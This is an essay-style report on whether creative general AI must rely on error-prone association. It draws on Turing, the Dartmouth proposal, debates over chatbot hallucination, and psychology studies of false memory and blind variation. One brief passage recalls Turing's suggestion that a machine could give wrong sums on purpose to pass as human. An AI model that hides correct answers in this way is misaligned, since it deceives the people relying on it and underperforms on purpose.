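# Does Creativity in General AI Require Error-Prone Associative Thinking?

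## The claim, its terms and its history

Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that a machine able to create, and to think about any subject, would have to work by loose association and so would inevitably make mistakes. Others reply that a well-built machine could avoid the mistakes, or that building mistakes in makes a system harder to predict and control. The argument is about as old as the electronic computer. It returned to public attention in 2023, when companies selling chatbots had to explain why their products made things up.

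One example shows why the idea appeals. In *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, Oliver Bown, who studies machines that make art and music, describes asking OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to complete the title of a 2004 paper by Keith L. Downing beginning "Development and the …". GPT-4 gave "Development and the Baldwin Effect: Evolution by Any Other Name?" Bown explains that the words after the colon are the title of a different paper, on alternative models of biological evolution. The model had combined two closely related things into a false title.

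A biologist does much the same thing when she combines findings from two papers and begins to suspect that an old drug would work on a new disease. She can't tell from the combination alone whether she has made a discovery or an error like a made-up title. *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026) says the technology could help scientists find a promising drug or convince them of a biological effect that isn't there.

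### Terms

Under the usual definition of creativity, a product must be both original and in some way effective or valuable. A random string of letters is new but worthless, so it doesn't qualify. In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) review the conditions that philosophers have added. Margaret Boden also required the product to be surprising, and Berys Gaut required it to come from an intention. In Gaut's example, a person knocks over some paints in a studio, and they happen to land on a canvas as a beautiful and original picture. Gaut denies that this person was creative, because the picture was the result of luck. Pearson and colleagues replace the requirement of intention with one of ability, by which they mean a way of being organised that could produce new and valuable things in other circumstances too. On either view, a single lucky mistake is poor evidence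 of creativity.

Boden also divided creativity into three kinds. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does. Exploratory creativity means finding something nobody had found before within an accepted style or set of rules, such as a new chess opening or a new theorem from old axioms. Transformational creativity changes the rules so that people can think what they could not think before, as geometers did when they gave up Euclid's postulate about parallel lines. Loose association fits the combinational kind best. Exploratory creativity may not need it, since a theorem-prover may work out the consequences of its axioms by strict deduction alone.

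An associative process moves from one idea to another because the two are similar or have occurred together before, without a rule that guarantees the step is valid. Most English speakers who read "the tail that wags the" will supply "dog" by association. In long division, by contrast, a rule justifies every step. A language model's basic operation, estimating which text is likely to come next, is associative, although a model can use it to write out a long division correctly.

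In this report, a candidate is an idea, answer or design that has been proposed but not yet accepted. The generator is the part of a system that proposes candidates. The checker, which can be another part of the system or an outside test, accepts or rejects them. Psychologists use "divergent thinking" to mean producing many different ideas and "convergent thinking" to mean looking for one that meets the requirements. Brainstorming deliberately separates the two by leaving judgment until later.

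Generators also differ in sightedness, meaning how strongly they are already guided towards candidates that will succeed. Bown, following the psychologist Dean Simonton, thinks creative search is largely blind, but warns that blind does not mean random. A radar's search, for example, is blind because it sweeps the whole sky without information about where the aircraft is, but it is not random because the sweep follows a fixed order.

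Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. This history comes from *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework that divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and problem solving.

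Predictability is how well people can tell in advance what a system will do. A claim about it must specify whether it concerns the exact output, the outcome, or the limits within which the output will fall. An amateur playing a strong chess program can't predict its next move, but can predict that the move will be legal and that the program will win. Controllability is how reliably people can set, limit, correct or stop what a system does. Some thinkers, including the physicist David Deutsch, expect a truly creative mind to resist both prediction and control. But output can be unpredictable without creativity or error. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing described a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that was given one sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies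 to predict the next one.

### Five things that people call error

Much of the disagreement comes from switching between five meanings of "error". A system can err in any one of these senses without erring in the other four.

A wrong guess is a candidate that turns out to be false or useless. Often the checker discards it. Turing imagined a machine looking for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. If it starts at 51 and counts up, it makes thirty wrong guesses before reaching 81, which works because 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. The machine uses no randomness, works as designed, and prints one correct answer.

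A machine can assert a falsehood without malfunctioning. Turing also gave the example of a machine that works perfectly but only types "0 = 1" over and over. When a language model presents a false statement as true, people now say that it hallucinates.

Randomness and falsehood are different, but they are easy to confuse because language models have a setting, the temperature, that controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word. A program that picks at random which of two correct proofs to print is never wrong. *The Promethean Dilemma of AI at the Intersection of Hallucination and Creativity*, published in Communications of the ACM, points out that a model with almost no randomness will still hallucinate whenever it gives the wrong words the higher probability.

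Error can also mean deviation from a training objective. Developers train a language model, at least initially, to match the text it learns from. If a misquotation appears more often in that text than the correct wording, a model that always gave the correct wording would deviate from that objective even though it was accurate. Conversely, GPT-4's invented paper title is false but may well involve little or no deviation, because the objective favors plausible continuations.

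Last, a system can do harm. Bown describes a supermarket app that invented recipes from a customer's shopping and recommended an "aromatic water mix" that would have produced chlorine gas. He sees this less as a factual mistake than as a lack of contact with real-world concerns such as death. A clearer example of harm without factual error would be a system that gives a poisoner the accurate instructions he asked for.

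Even if someone proved that creative machines must discard bad guesses, it would take further argument to show that they must mislead their users, let alone poison them.

### Turing's remark on infallibility

In his *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Turing (1947) told the London Mathematical Society that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent," the sentence people most like to quote on this subject. In context, his claim is narrower than the thesis that creativity in general AI requires error-prone associative thinking, though it sounds like the whole thesis when quoted alone.

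Turing was answering an objection from mathematical logic. For certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable or unprovable. A machine can list all the proofs and answer "provable" when it finds one for the formula in question, but if there is none, it may run forever. According to the objection, a human mathematician would look for new methods and ought to reach a decision eventually. Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. He replied that it could be made to give an occasional wrong answer instead of no answer, and that mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, yet people forgive them and give them another chance.

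The theorem implies that any machine must either make errors or leave some questions unanswered. A machine that only lists proofs never asserts anything false, but it never answers some questions. "Infallible" therefore has to mean here that a machine answers every question correctly, which no machine can do, whether or not it is intelligent. The theorem has nothing to do with association and little to do with creativity. Turing added that such theorems don't establish how much intelligence a machine might show if it isn't expected to be infallible.

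*Intelligent Machinery*, the report Turing wrote the following year for the National Physical Laboratory, is a better source for the thesis. He says there that intelligence does not require avoiding mistakes, and he illustrates this with the young Gauss. A teacher sets the sum 15 + 18 + 21 + … + 54. The boy sees that the terms rise by equal steps and at once writes down 483, which is correct because there are fourteen terms and the first and last average 34.5. The teacher then sets several similar sums, followed by 23 + 34 + 45 + … + 100 + 112 + 122 + … + 199. The terms seem to rise in equal steps of eleven, but the ninth is 112 where it should be 111. Turing suggests that Gauss might miss this and use his shortcut, which would give 1,887 instead of the true sum, 1,888. Slower children, adding term by term, would probably have got it right.

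Here the same mental step, "this resembles the ones before", gives a brilliant answer once and a false one the next time. Gauss could have avoided the false answer by checking every gap between neighbouring terms. But checking the sixteen gaps would have taken about as much work as the shortcut saved, since adding the numbers takes sixteen additions.

### Two kinds of mistake, and a good deal of chance

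By 1950 Turing was dealing with the opposite complaint, that machines cannot make mistakes and so cannot think. He distinguished errors of functioning from errors of conclusion. Errors of functioning occur when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine do something its designers did not intend. An abstract machine, idealised by mathematicians, cannot have these errors by definition. Errors of conclusion can arise only when the machine's output has a meaning, and a machine with no faults can still make them. Besides the machine that types "0 = 1", Turing gave the more serious example of one that draws conclusions by scientific induction, generalising from observed cases. Such a method must sometimes lead to a wrong result.

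This supports the thesis, but only for errors in induction. Another passage in the same paper counts against the thesis. Turing says that the rules of logic permit a great many valid next steps at each stage of an argument, and that the choice among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one but does not affect whether the reasoning is sound. If he is right, a machine could be highly original in mathematics without taking a single invalid step.

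He also thought it wise to give a learning machine a random element. In the search for a number, a machine could draw numbers at random until one worked, with no need to remember which it had tried, whereas a machine that goes in order may first have to cross an enormous stretch with no solutions in it. Turing preferred the random method where there are many solutions. (His own puzzle has just one, 81, so counting up from 51 does much better there.)

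Readers sometimes cite another passage, the sample conversation in which the machine adds 34,957 and 70,764 and gives 105,621 instead of 105,721. IEEE Spectrum's *Turing's Error* describes the mistake as probably deliberate, since Turing says elsewhere in the paper that a machine could make arithmetic mistakes on purpose to pass for a human. A machine that does this already has the right answer and is hiding it, so the mistake is not evidence about whether creativity requires error.

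In August 1955, four researchers sought funding for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, the meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) listed seven topics, the last of which was "Randomness and Creativity". The researchers conjectured that creative thinking differs from competent but unimaginative thinking by the addition of some randomness, which intuition must guide for it to be efficient. They described a hunch as controlled randomness within otherwise orderly thought, and called their conjecture attractive and "clearly incomplete".

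The conjecture is about randomness. McCarthy and colleagues did not say that a creative machine would assert falsehoods, and they did not explain the guiding intuition, on which the conjecture mostly depends. Under another heading, they noted that a machine that can test mechanically whether an answer is valid can solve the problem by trying all possible answers in order, but they dismissed this method as inefficient. Interest in this early work has revived recently. In *Q&A*, Zewe (2026) interviews the historian Benjamin Lindquist about the randomness and irrationality that researchers built into early AI to mimic human creativity.

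### Hallucination as a feature

The dispute is now about falsehood rather than noise. In February 2023, Mikhail Parakhin, who then ran Microsoft's search engine Bing, stated the strong view as an equation, "Hallucinations = creativity" (recorded in Willison, 2023). He reasoned that one can clamp down on hallucination, but the system then says "I don't know" all the time or reads out its search results. In other words, it loses breadth, the share of all valid outputs that it can produce. He wanted instead to fix the tone, which sounded too confident.

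Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said something similar at a Salesforce conference that year. According to ITPro's *OpenAI's Sam Altman*, he tied much of the value of these systems to the fact that they hallucinate. He also argued, according to SmartCompany, that we already have databases for looking things up, and that the power of the new systems lies in coming up with new ideas. Andrej Karpathy, then also at OpenAI, went further and called language models "dream machines". In The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy*, he argues that a model is always dreaming, usually with useful results, and that we call it "hallucination" only when the result is false. He grants that hallucination is a problem in an assistant, and The Decoder reports that he saw room to make assistants more accurate.

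A milder position is that making things up is a fault in some uses and valuable in others. O'Reilly's *AI Hallucinations* calls it a bug in an application that writes news but central to human creativity. Chain of Thought's *Are AI hallucinations always bad?* (2026), from a podcast's website, says much the same about factual and creative work in general. This is sensible advice about where to use a chatbot, but it doesn't help with science, where people want ideas that are both new and true.

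Bown objects to this argument because people are rather good at being creative without getting their facts wrong, which makes creativity a weak excuse for inaccuracy. He partly agrees with Karpathy about the mechanism, and accepts that one might call everything GPT-4 does hallucination, since the model never compares what it writes with the world. But he draws the opposite conclusion, that a system that only generates has half of what is needed, because human creativity combines generating with evaluating. The user is left to do the evaluating. He concedes that temporarily suspending disbelief may help creative work, and that GPT-4 came close to combining generation with evaluation when it wrote code, ran it and adjusted its next step to the result.

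The column in Communications of the ACM takes an intermediate position, hypothesizing that a model with no hallucination could still be creative, but only in a predictable way. It does not test this hypothesis.

### The argument and its four strengths

Behind these remarks lies an argument that can be set out in four premises:

1. General intelligence needs creativity.
2. Creativity needs candidates whose worth is not yet known.
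3. Such candidates come from loose association.
4. Loose association errs.

Hence a generally intelligent machine will err.

The opening premise, that a general AI would be creative, is fairly safe. Burnell and colleagues do not list creativity among their ten faculties, but one reason they give is that novelty and quality may be general features of intelligent behaviour. It would be odd to say that a machine has every human cognitive ability except creativity. Their framework grades what a system can do and is neutral about how it does it, so the definition of AGI does not imply associative thinking.

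The second premise is close to true by definition. Bown cites the psychologist Teresa Amabile, who describes creative problems as those without a known solution, which people must approach using rules of thumb. If a procedure were certain to produce a valuable result, we would call it calculation. Still, "not yet known to be worth anything" is a weaker condition than "possibly false". For example, the theorems a machine derives by valid steps are guaranteed to be true, but the machine may be unable to identify which ones anybody will care about.

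The third premise is the first doubtful one, because a machine has alternatives to association. It can try every possibility in order, choose at random, or choose among valid steps, and the texts of 1950 and 1955 mention all of these methods. To defend the premise, one has to argue that they are too slow for all but small problems, which may be true but is a claim about speed.

The fourth premise is true of the generator, as the Gauss story shows. But concluding that the whole system outputs anything false requires a further premise, which people rarely state, that no checker catches the wrong guesses first. In the number puzzle, the checker is perfect and takes almost no effort to run. Checking a new drug takes years of trials. The argument as it stands shows only that the generator makes wrong guesses. Whether the system outputs them depends on how good the checking is and how much time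 and effort it takes.

The conclusion also comes in four strengths, which call for different evidence:

- Any possible mind that creates must err.
- Any mind with limited time, memory and data must err if it is to create.
- Systems built the way today's are built must err if they are to create.
- Errors sometimes help, whether or not anything requires them.

If "err" means asserting falsehoods, the claim about any possible mind looks too strong. Given unlimited time and a mechanical test for correct answers, a machine can try every answer and announce only the one that passes. Induction is harder for a critic of the claim to handle, because computing can't supply observations that nobody has made. Even there, a mind could state its conclusions as probabilities and assert nothing more.

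The claim about limited minds is harder to dismiss. Gauss's shortcut was useful because he did not check every gap, and a mind with limited resources will often be in his position. How much error it must accept depends on how difficult checking is, which varies enormously from one field to another. Parakhin and Karpathy were describing existing language models, so their statements apply to present architectures and could stop being true with the next design. Read literally, Altman said only that hallucination and value go together in these systems. That could be because the errors do some good, or because one mechanism produces both the good ideas and the bad ones. In the second case, a better checker would remove the errors without reducing creativity.

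## What human creativity shows about loose association and memory error

The idea that creative thinking relies on loose association comes from psychology, where researchers have tested it on people for more than sixty years. They have also asked whether the most creative thinkers make more mistakes, and have studied false memories most closely.

### Mednick's theory of association

Mednick (1962), in *The associative basis of the creative process*, described creative thinking as forming associated ideas into new combinations that are useful or meet some requirement. He considered the result more creative when the ideas were further apart. He proposed that some people reach distant ideas and others don't because they differ in what he called associative hierarchies.

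An associative hierarchy ranks the things a word brings to mind by how strongly the word evokes them. In a steep hierarchy, "table" evokes "chair" so strongly that few other words come to mind. In a flat one, "chair" is only slightly ahead of "leg" and "food". As Beaty, Silvia and Nusbaum (2014) explain Mednick's theory, people with steep hierarchies give the common answers at once and soon run out, while people with flat ones keep producing remote answers. Mednick expected people with flat hierarchies to start more slowly, because they have no dominant answer ready, and to overtake the others later.

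He built the Remote Associates Test on this theory. Each item gives three words, such as "rat", "blue" and "cottage", and asks for a fourth that links them. "Blue" may suggest "sky", and "rat" may suggest "trap", but neither fits the other two words. "Cheese" is a less obvious response to each word alone, but it fits all three, since rats proverbially eat cheese, and blue cheese and cottage cheese are both cheeses. People can find candidates by association and check them against the three words, so their wrong guesses need never appear in their answers. Because each item has one solution, psychologists treat the test as a measure of convergent thinking.

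The theory has done less well than the test. Many early studies used the Remote Associates Test to identify creative people and then studied how they associate, which is close to circular because the test measures association. Benedek and Neubauer (2013), in *Revisiting Mednick's Model on Creativity-Related Differences in Associative Hierarchies*, avoided this by sorting 150 students using a test of unusual uses for objects and the students' own reports of how creative they were. For each of six words, such as "street" and "king", the students had a minute to write down everything that came to mind.

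The ten most common responses were equally strong in both groups, whereas Mednick's theory predicts that the least creative third would rely on them more. A creative student was as likely as an uncreative one to answer "street" with "car". The creative students were faster, however, giving about 16 responses a minute against 13. Everyone's answers became rarer as the minute went on, so the faster students reached the rare ones sooner. Once Benedek and Neubauer allowed for the number of responses, most of the difference in rarity disappeared. *Creative thinking from an information processing perspective* (Coney and Serna, 1995) reported an earlier experiment on how much a related word speeds up the recognition of another, and its results did not support Mednick either.

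Benedek and Neubauer could compare only common associations, since too few people give any particular rare one to measure its strength, so the hierarchies might still differ among rarer associations. Researchers now look for such differences by mapping semantic networks, in which concepts are points and associations are links. *Creativity, the fountain of youth* (Campidelli, Domanti and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent studies have found more flexible networks in creative people. In the paper's own comparison, the network changes typical of older adults accompanied lower creative performance, but the more creative older adults had networks about as flexible as those of the less creative young adults. Campidelli and colleagues suggest that creativity may protect the network, though a flexible network might equally keep people creative.

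A rich set of associations in semantic memory gives a thinker more to draw on, but it may also keep leading her back to what she knows (Beaty, Kenett and colleagues, 2022). The loosest associations do not seem to be the most creative. Benedek and Neubauer describe an older study by Gough, who compared people's word associations with ratings of their creativity by colleagues and supervisors. People with higher ratings gave more of the moderately unusual responses, those that between 1% and 10% of people give, but not more of the responses that almost nobody else gives.

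### The word-list test for false memories

Anyone who reads the words "note, sound, piano, sing, radio, band" is likely to think of "music", which is not among them. The Deese-Roediger-McDermott procedure uses this tendency to test memory. Participants study several such lists, each built around a missing word called the critical lure, and later either write down the words they remember or pick them out from a mixture of old and new ones. *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults* cites an experiment in which participants accepted 81% of the lures as words they had studied, and reports that people often feel they are re-experiencing the moment they "saw" the word.

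If the associative thinking that finds "cheese" in a Remote Associates item also produces the false memory of "music", people who solve more of these items should be more prone to such false memories. *Convergent, but not divergent, thinking predicts susceptibility to associative memory illusions* (Dewhurst, Thorley and colleagues, 2011) tested 55 people and found that those who solved more Remote Associates items also falsely recognised more lures. But performance on the Alternative Uses Task, the standard measure of divergent thinking, did not predict false recognition. In this task, people list unusual uses for an ordinary object, and Dewhurst and colleagues scored only the originality of the answers.

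In *Linking creativity and false memory*, Thakral, Devitt and colleagues (2021) repeated the study online and added a quantity score, which combined the number of uses, their variety, their detail and how many were appropriate. They ran two experiments, with 52 people in each analysis. Participants studied eight lists of twelve words, then had eight minutes to list uses for a brick and another eight for 24 Remote Associates items. In the first experiment, they falsely recognized 51% of the lures, which were associated with the studied words, but only 9% of unrelated new words. The second experiment added a free recall test. The correlations with false memory, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, were as follows.

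| Creativity score | False recognition, experiment 1 | False recognition, experiment 2 | False recall, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Associates Test | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Quantity of uses | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Originality of uses | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

After a correction for the number of comparisons, only 0.59, 0.49 and 0.51 remained significant.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both link false recognition to convergent thinking, and neither finds a reliable link with originality. Thakral and colleagues also link false recognition to the quantity of ideas people produce, which Dewhurst and colleagues had not measured. It is still unclear whether convergent thinking or quantity matters more. When Thakral and colleagues put all three scores into one analysis, only the Remote Associates Test predicted false recognition in the first experiment, and only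 quantity did in the second.

The weakest result in the table, the one for originality, matters most to the thesis that creativity needs error. Raters judged originality by both novelty and appropriateness, so it comes closer to the usual sense of creativity than the other measures do, such as the number of uses someone can list for a brick, which may all be dull. Samples of about fifty people can easily miss a modest correlation, so these experiments don't rule one out. The Remote Associates Test is also an imperfect measure of creativity because its scores correlate moderately to highly with intelligence and problem solving, as *Investigating age-related differences in semantic control mechanisms involved in creative cognition* points out.

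Some of the link with recognition could come from a general readiness to respond, since a person who types many uses may also tick many boxes. In both experiments, people who picked more lures also picked more of the words they had seen. The recall results are harder to explain this way, because people who listed more uses for the brick recalled more lures but not more of the real words.

A larger study weakens the case considerably. *Are Creative People More Susceptible to False Memory?* reports on 334 adults who took four memory tasks and listed uses for two objects. The number of uses listed was linked to false recognition on only one of the four tasks, for one of the two objects, and only among the younger adults. When the researchers pooled what the tasks had in common, younger adults with more original ideas were less prone to false memory. In *Age-related differences in the relationship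 between creative thinking and false memory*, Thakral, Picado and colleagues (2026) again found the link with false recognition in younger adults but not in older ones, although the link with false recall held in both groups.

Proneness to false memory may not be a single general trait that creativity could be linked to. *Age-related changes in susceptibility to false memories in different tasks* compared the word-list test with a test in which people receive misleading information about something they have seen. Younger adults who made more errors on one test did not make more on the other.

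### Whether the error does any work

The correlations don't show whether association and false memory share a cause, so a few experiments have tried to test this by changing one and measuring the other. Thakral and colleagues describe earlier work with a short training exercise in which people practise recalling a past experience in detail. The training increased both the number of uses people could think of for an object and their false recall of lures, but it did not make their ideas more original or improve their scores on the Remote Associates Test. Because the same training increased both ideas and errors, this result is better evidence of a shared process than any correlation between people.

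In another experiment, the false memory itself appeared to help. Howe, Garner and colleagues (2011), in *A brighter side to memory illusions*, gave children and adults remote-associate problems. Half of the problems followed word lists whose lures were the solutions. When participants had falsely recalled the lure, they solved the problem more often and faster.

Having the right word in mind helps someone solve the problem, and the mistaken belief that it was on the list adds nothing to that. A person who thought of the word and correctly remembered that it had not been on the list could, at least in principle, have solved the problem just as well. The false recall may only be a sign of how strongly the word had come to mind. *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs*, a philosophical paper, draws this distinction. It attributes the benefit to the mechanisms behind the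 illusion, which help people organise what they learn and retain its general meaning, and finds no further benefit, in the standard case, in the false belief.

One leading explanation of the illusion also has two parts. According to *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm*, reading related words activates the lure, and the person then fails to notice that it came from her own thoughts and not from the list. The first part is association and the second is a lapse in checking, which can vary separately. In *Intuitive thinking predicts false memory formation*, people whom researchers nudged towards intuitive thinking recalled more lures. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to weaker inhibition, meaning they were worse at holding back a word that had come strongly to mind.

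### Weak filters and wandering minds

Other research looks at what people fail to ignore. After a sound has repeatedly signaled nothing, people are slower to learn that it now signals something, an effect psychologists call latent inhibition. Some people show less of it, perhaps because they never stopped attending to the sound, and such "leaky" attention might supply material for unusual combinations.

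Shelley Carson and two colleagues at Harvard tested this idea on students. Harvard's *The links between creativity, intelligence, and mental illness* reports that 182 students took part and that the tests used repeated strings of nonsense syllables. *Decreased latent inhibition is associated with increased creative achievement in high-functioning individuals* (Carson, Peterson and Higgins, 2003) combined two studies of young people with high IQs and found that high creative achievers had less latent inhibition than low achievers. The effect size was r = 0.31, which corresponds to about a tenth of the variation between people.

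Badiola-Lekue, Arriola and Rodríguez (2025), in *The relationship between latent inhibition, divergent thinking, and eyewitness memory*, found nearly the same figure with a video game. Players had to hit baseballs that flew too fast to react to, so they could succeed only by learning that a dog's bark came just before each ball. Half of the 116 students had already heard the bark ten times with no ball following. In this group, faster learners tended to score higher on divergent thinking (r = 0.305). The other group showed no such relationship. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and with 58 people in the group, the estimate is rough.

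Their students also watched a video of a theft and wrote down what they had seen. Those with weaker latent inhibition mentioned more incidental details, such as a painting above the window. If weak filtering led people into error, false details should have turned up as well, but the 116 accounts contained only six false items, too few to analyse. In this small test, the extra details were nearly all true. Badiola-Lekue and colleagues also offer a rival explanation, in which these people ignore something irrelevant at first but quickly attend to it again when it starts to matter, which would mean they have unusually good control of their attention.

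*Human latent inhibition*, a review, shows that small changes in method alter the latent inhibition effect. It also describes failures to replicate the better-known finding that the effect is weak in people with schizophrenia or with a milder tendency towards similar experiences. Those failures do not concern creativity directly, but they are a reason for caution about a modest correlation that depends on the same kind of test.

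The evidence on mind-wandering is weaker still. In an influential experiment by Baird and colleagues, which *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation* describes, people listed unusual uses for objects, took a break, and tried again. Some did an easy task during the break, some did a demanding one, some sat quietly, and some had no break at all. Only those with the easy task improved, and they also reported more thoughts unrelated to what they were doing. The natural conclusion was that letting the mind drift helps. (The writer Gwern has proposed a comparable daydreaming loop for language models.)

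But Baird and colleagues asked about mind-wandering only afterwards, with a questionnaire, and an easy task may help for other reasons, such as giving people a rest from the problem. Smeekens and Kane later interrupted people during the break to ask what they were thinking about, which depends less on memory. *Propensity or diversity?* calls the evidence for a benefit inconsistent, and *Balancing spontaneous and controlled thought* calls it mixed. Even a solid result would show little about the role of error, because having an idle thought about a brick is different from making a false statement about it.

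### Control and evaluation

Loose associations alone do not seem to make people creative. Benedek and Neubauer cite a study by Merten and Fischer in which writers and actors, when free to respond to words as they liked, gave even more unusual associations than patients with schizophrenia did. When asked for common associations, the writers and actors gave answers as ordinary as anyone's, but the patients did not. Benedek and Neubauer conclude that creative people can produce uncommon thoughts, while people with psychosis cannot avoid them.

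They explain the speed of their own creative students in a similar way. To keep finding new associations, a person has to suppress the obvious answer and the ones she has already given, which takes executive control. Carson's later "shared vulnerability" model gives control a comparable role. *Creativity and schizophrenia spectrum disorders across the arts and sciences* explains the model this way: weak filtering lets a wider range of material reach awareness, but in extreme forms it leaves people open to severely disordered thinking. Good working memory, reasoning and inhibition protect them and let them use the material. It may matter that Carson and colleagues found their effect in young people with high IQs.

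The evidence for control is uneven too. Lloyd-Cox (2024) found that divergent thinking was related to cognitive inhibition in one study, but found no relationship with measures of executive function in another. Convergent thinking was related to the ability to update working memory. *Exploring Neural Signal Complexity* could not replicate an earlier finding that inhibition explains much of the link between intelligence and creative thinking, though the study had a small sample and used only one test of inhibition. Lloyd-Cox's brain-imaging work broadly suggests that creative thought has separate phases of generating and evaluating ideas, which fits Bown's view that generating is only half of what creativity needs.

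### From people to machines

Even if later studies found a strong and reliable correlation between creativity and false memory, it would still be a correlation within one kind of brain. Thakral and colleagues favour the hypothesis that people use the same flexible process of retrieving and recombining pieces of experience both to remember the past and to imagine what has never happened. If they are right, a remembered word and an imagined one can feel alike, and the person has to judge which is which.

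A computer doesn't have to be built that way. A program could use a language model to associate the listed words with "music", use that word in a poem, and check a saved copy of the list when asked whether "music" was on it. It could make no mistakes on the word-list test, however loosely it associated. A language model that answers from its training alone is closer to the human case. The false paper title that GPT-4 gave Bown resembles a critical lure, which fits the theme of a list but was never on it.

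*False memory susceptibility is correlated with categorisation ability in humans* raises the possibility that false memories are an unavoidable by-product of the ability to link separate memories, which people need to sort things into categories. This is a better argument for the thesis than the correlation because it might also apply to machines. Any system that keeps only the gist of its experience will sometimes mistake something new that fits the gist for something it has encountered before. But the argument applies only to systems that have discarded the details. A machine with enough storage can keep both the gist for generating ideas and an exact record for checking claims about the past.

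An exact record helps only with questions whose answers somebody has already written down. For example, it can't settle whether an old drug works on a new disease if nobody has tried it.

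## Whether searching for new ideas requires wrong guesses

Suppose a researcher has ten old drugs to try on a new disease, exactly one of which works, and she has no reason to favour any of them. She has a one in ten chance of starting with the right drug, and on average she will try four or five useless ones before she reaches it. A machine with the same information would do no better, whatever its design. Any searcher who doesn't know which candidate is right will probably propose some wrong ones, so this argument for error doesn't depend on the quirks of human memory.

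### Popper and Campbell

The philosopher Karl Popper (1962) made the argument central to his account of science. He agreed with David Hume that no number of observations logically guarantees a general law. He concluded that people leap to theories, often after a single observation, and then use further observations to try to refute them. He opposed the common view that scientists gather observations and then infer a theory from them. People reach a good theory, he wrote, by jumping "first to any theory", testing it, throwing it out if it is bad and inventing more. He added that not everybody can do this, but "there is no other way."

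Popper gives the example of puppies that sniffed at a lighted cigarette and turned away. A few days later they fled at the sight of a cigarette, and also from a rolled-up piece of white paper. After one experience they had something like a theory, which was right about cigarettes but wrong about paper. Popper thought that even an amoeba proceeds by trial and error, but that Einstein differs from it by looking for his own errors, so he can reject a bad theory without dying from it.

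Popper also warned against giving up a theory too easily, because one that fails a test may be nearly right. A searcher can keep working on such a theory without believing it or telling other people that it is true, so Popper's warning is not a reason to hold on to errors.

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell named the argument "blind variation and selective retention", and psychologists still debate it under that name. *The structure of creative cognition in the human brain* quotes the three things he thought the process needed: a way of introducing variation, a consistent way of selecting, and a way of preserving and reproducing the selected variations. By "blind" he meant, among other things, that the trials are uncorrelated with the solution, so a correct trial is no more likely at one point in the series than at another. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and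 Selective Retention*, quotes this definition and blames its vagueness for half a century of misunderstanding.

Campbell held that anyone who goes beyond existing knowledge must "of necessity" fumble in the dark. In *Universal Selection Theory*, Gary Cziko asks whether this is true merely by definition, like the statement that bachelors are unmarried. It very nearly is, because a discovery counts as new only if nobody knew it before. But the definition doesn't determine how many guesses will fail, which depends on what the searcher does know.

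Campbell also made a bolder, falsifiable claim that every genuine increase in knowledge rests on blind variation and selection. Cziko thinks this goes too far if it covers every way one thing comes to fit another. A locksmith can push a blank key into a lock and use the marks left on it to cut a working key, without trying any wrong keys first. Cziko still accepts the claim for new knowledge, because the key only copies information already in the lock. That seems fair for a key, but plenty of science also consists of reading information that already exists in nature, such as the sequence of a genome.

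### How sightedness weakens the conclusion

Hardly anyone searches blindly in Campbell's strict sense. As Stein and Lipton point out in *Where Guesses Come From* (1989), if scientists guessed at random, it would be a miracle that an astronomer's conjectures are usually about asteroids. According to Nanay's *Popper's Darwinian Analogy* (2011), Popper treated conjectures as random until the 1960s, when Imre Lakatos and others in his circle argued that scientists adjust their theories in response to particular objections. By 1965 Popper was writing that trials are not completely random, because an organism learns from its mistakes which kinds of trial to suppress.

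*A Neurocognitive Framework for Human Creative Thought* reports a broad consensus that human creativity is partly sighted, meaning that the search for ideas is partly guided. In *Error-Correction for AI Safety*, Aliman, Elands and colleagues (2020) explain that a thinker who doesn't know the solution still has an abstract idea of the goal, informed by expertise and by the problem itself, which rules out most of the possibilities before she considers them.

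Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, measures sightedness with three numbers between 0 and 1. For a given person and idea, *p* is the probability that the idea comes to mind at once, *u* is how useful it turns out to be, and *v* is how well the person knew its usefulness in advance. The idea's sightedness is *s* = *puv*. Its creativity is *c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*), so an idea scores highly if it is original, useful and surprising to the person who has it.

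| Kind of idea | *p* | *u* | *v* | Creativity | Sightedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine answer, such as one from the quadratic formula | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fairly likely idea that the person half knows will work | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Unlikely idea with a hunch behind it | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.045 |
| Lucky discovery | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An idea can be partly sighted and partly blind, like the one in the second row. But a highly creative idea can't be highly sighted, because raising *p* or *v* increases sightedness and reduces creativity. Simonton admits that this can look like a tautology, but replies that it has testable consequences. For example, highly sighted ideas should all be uncreative, while blind ones should range from worthless to brilliant.

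Lucky discoveries make it hard to argue from these formulas that creativity requires error. Someone who stumbles on a valuable idea at the first attempt gets the highest possible creativity score without having made a wrong guess. The formulas do require that she did not know beforehand that the idea would work.

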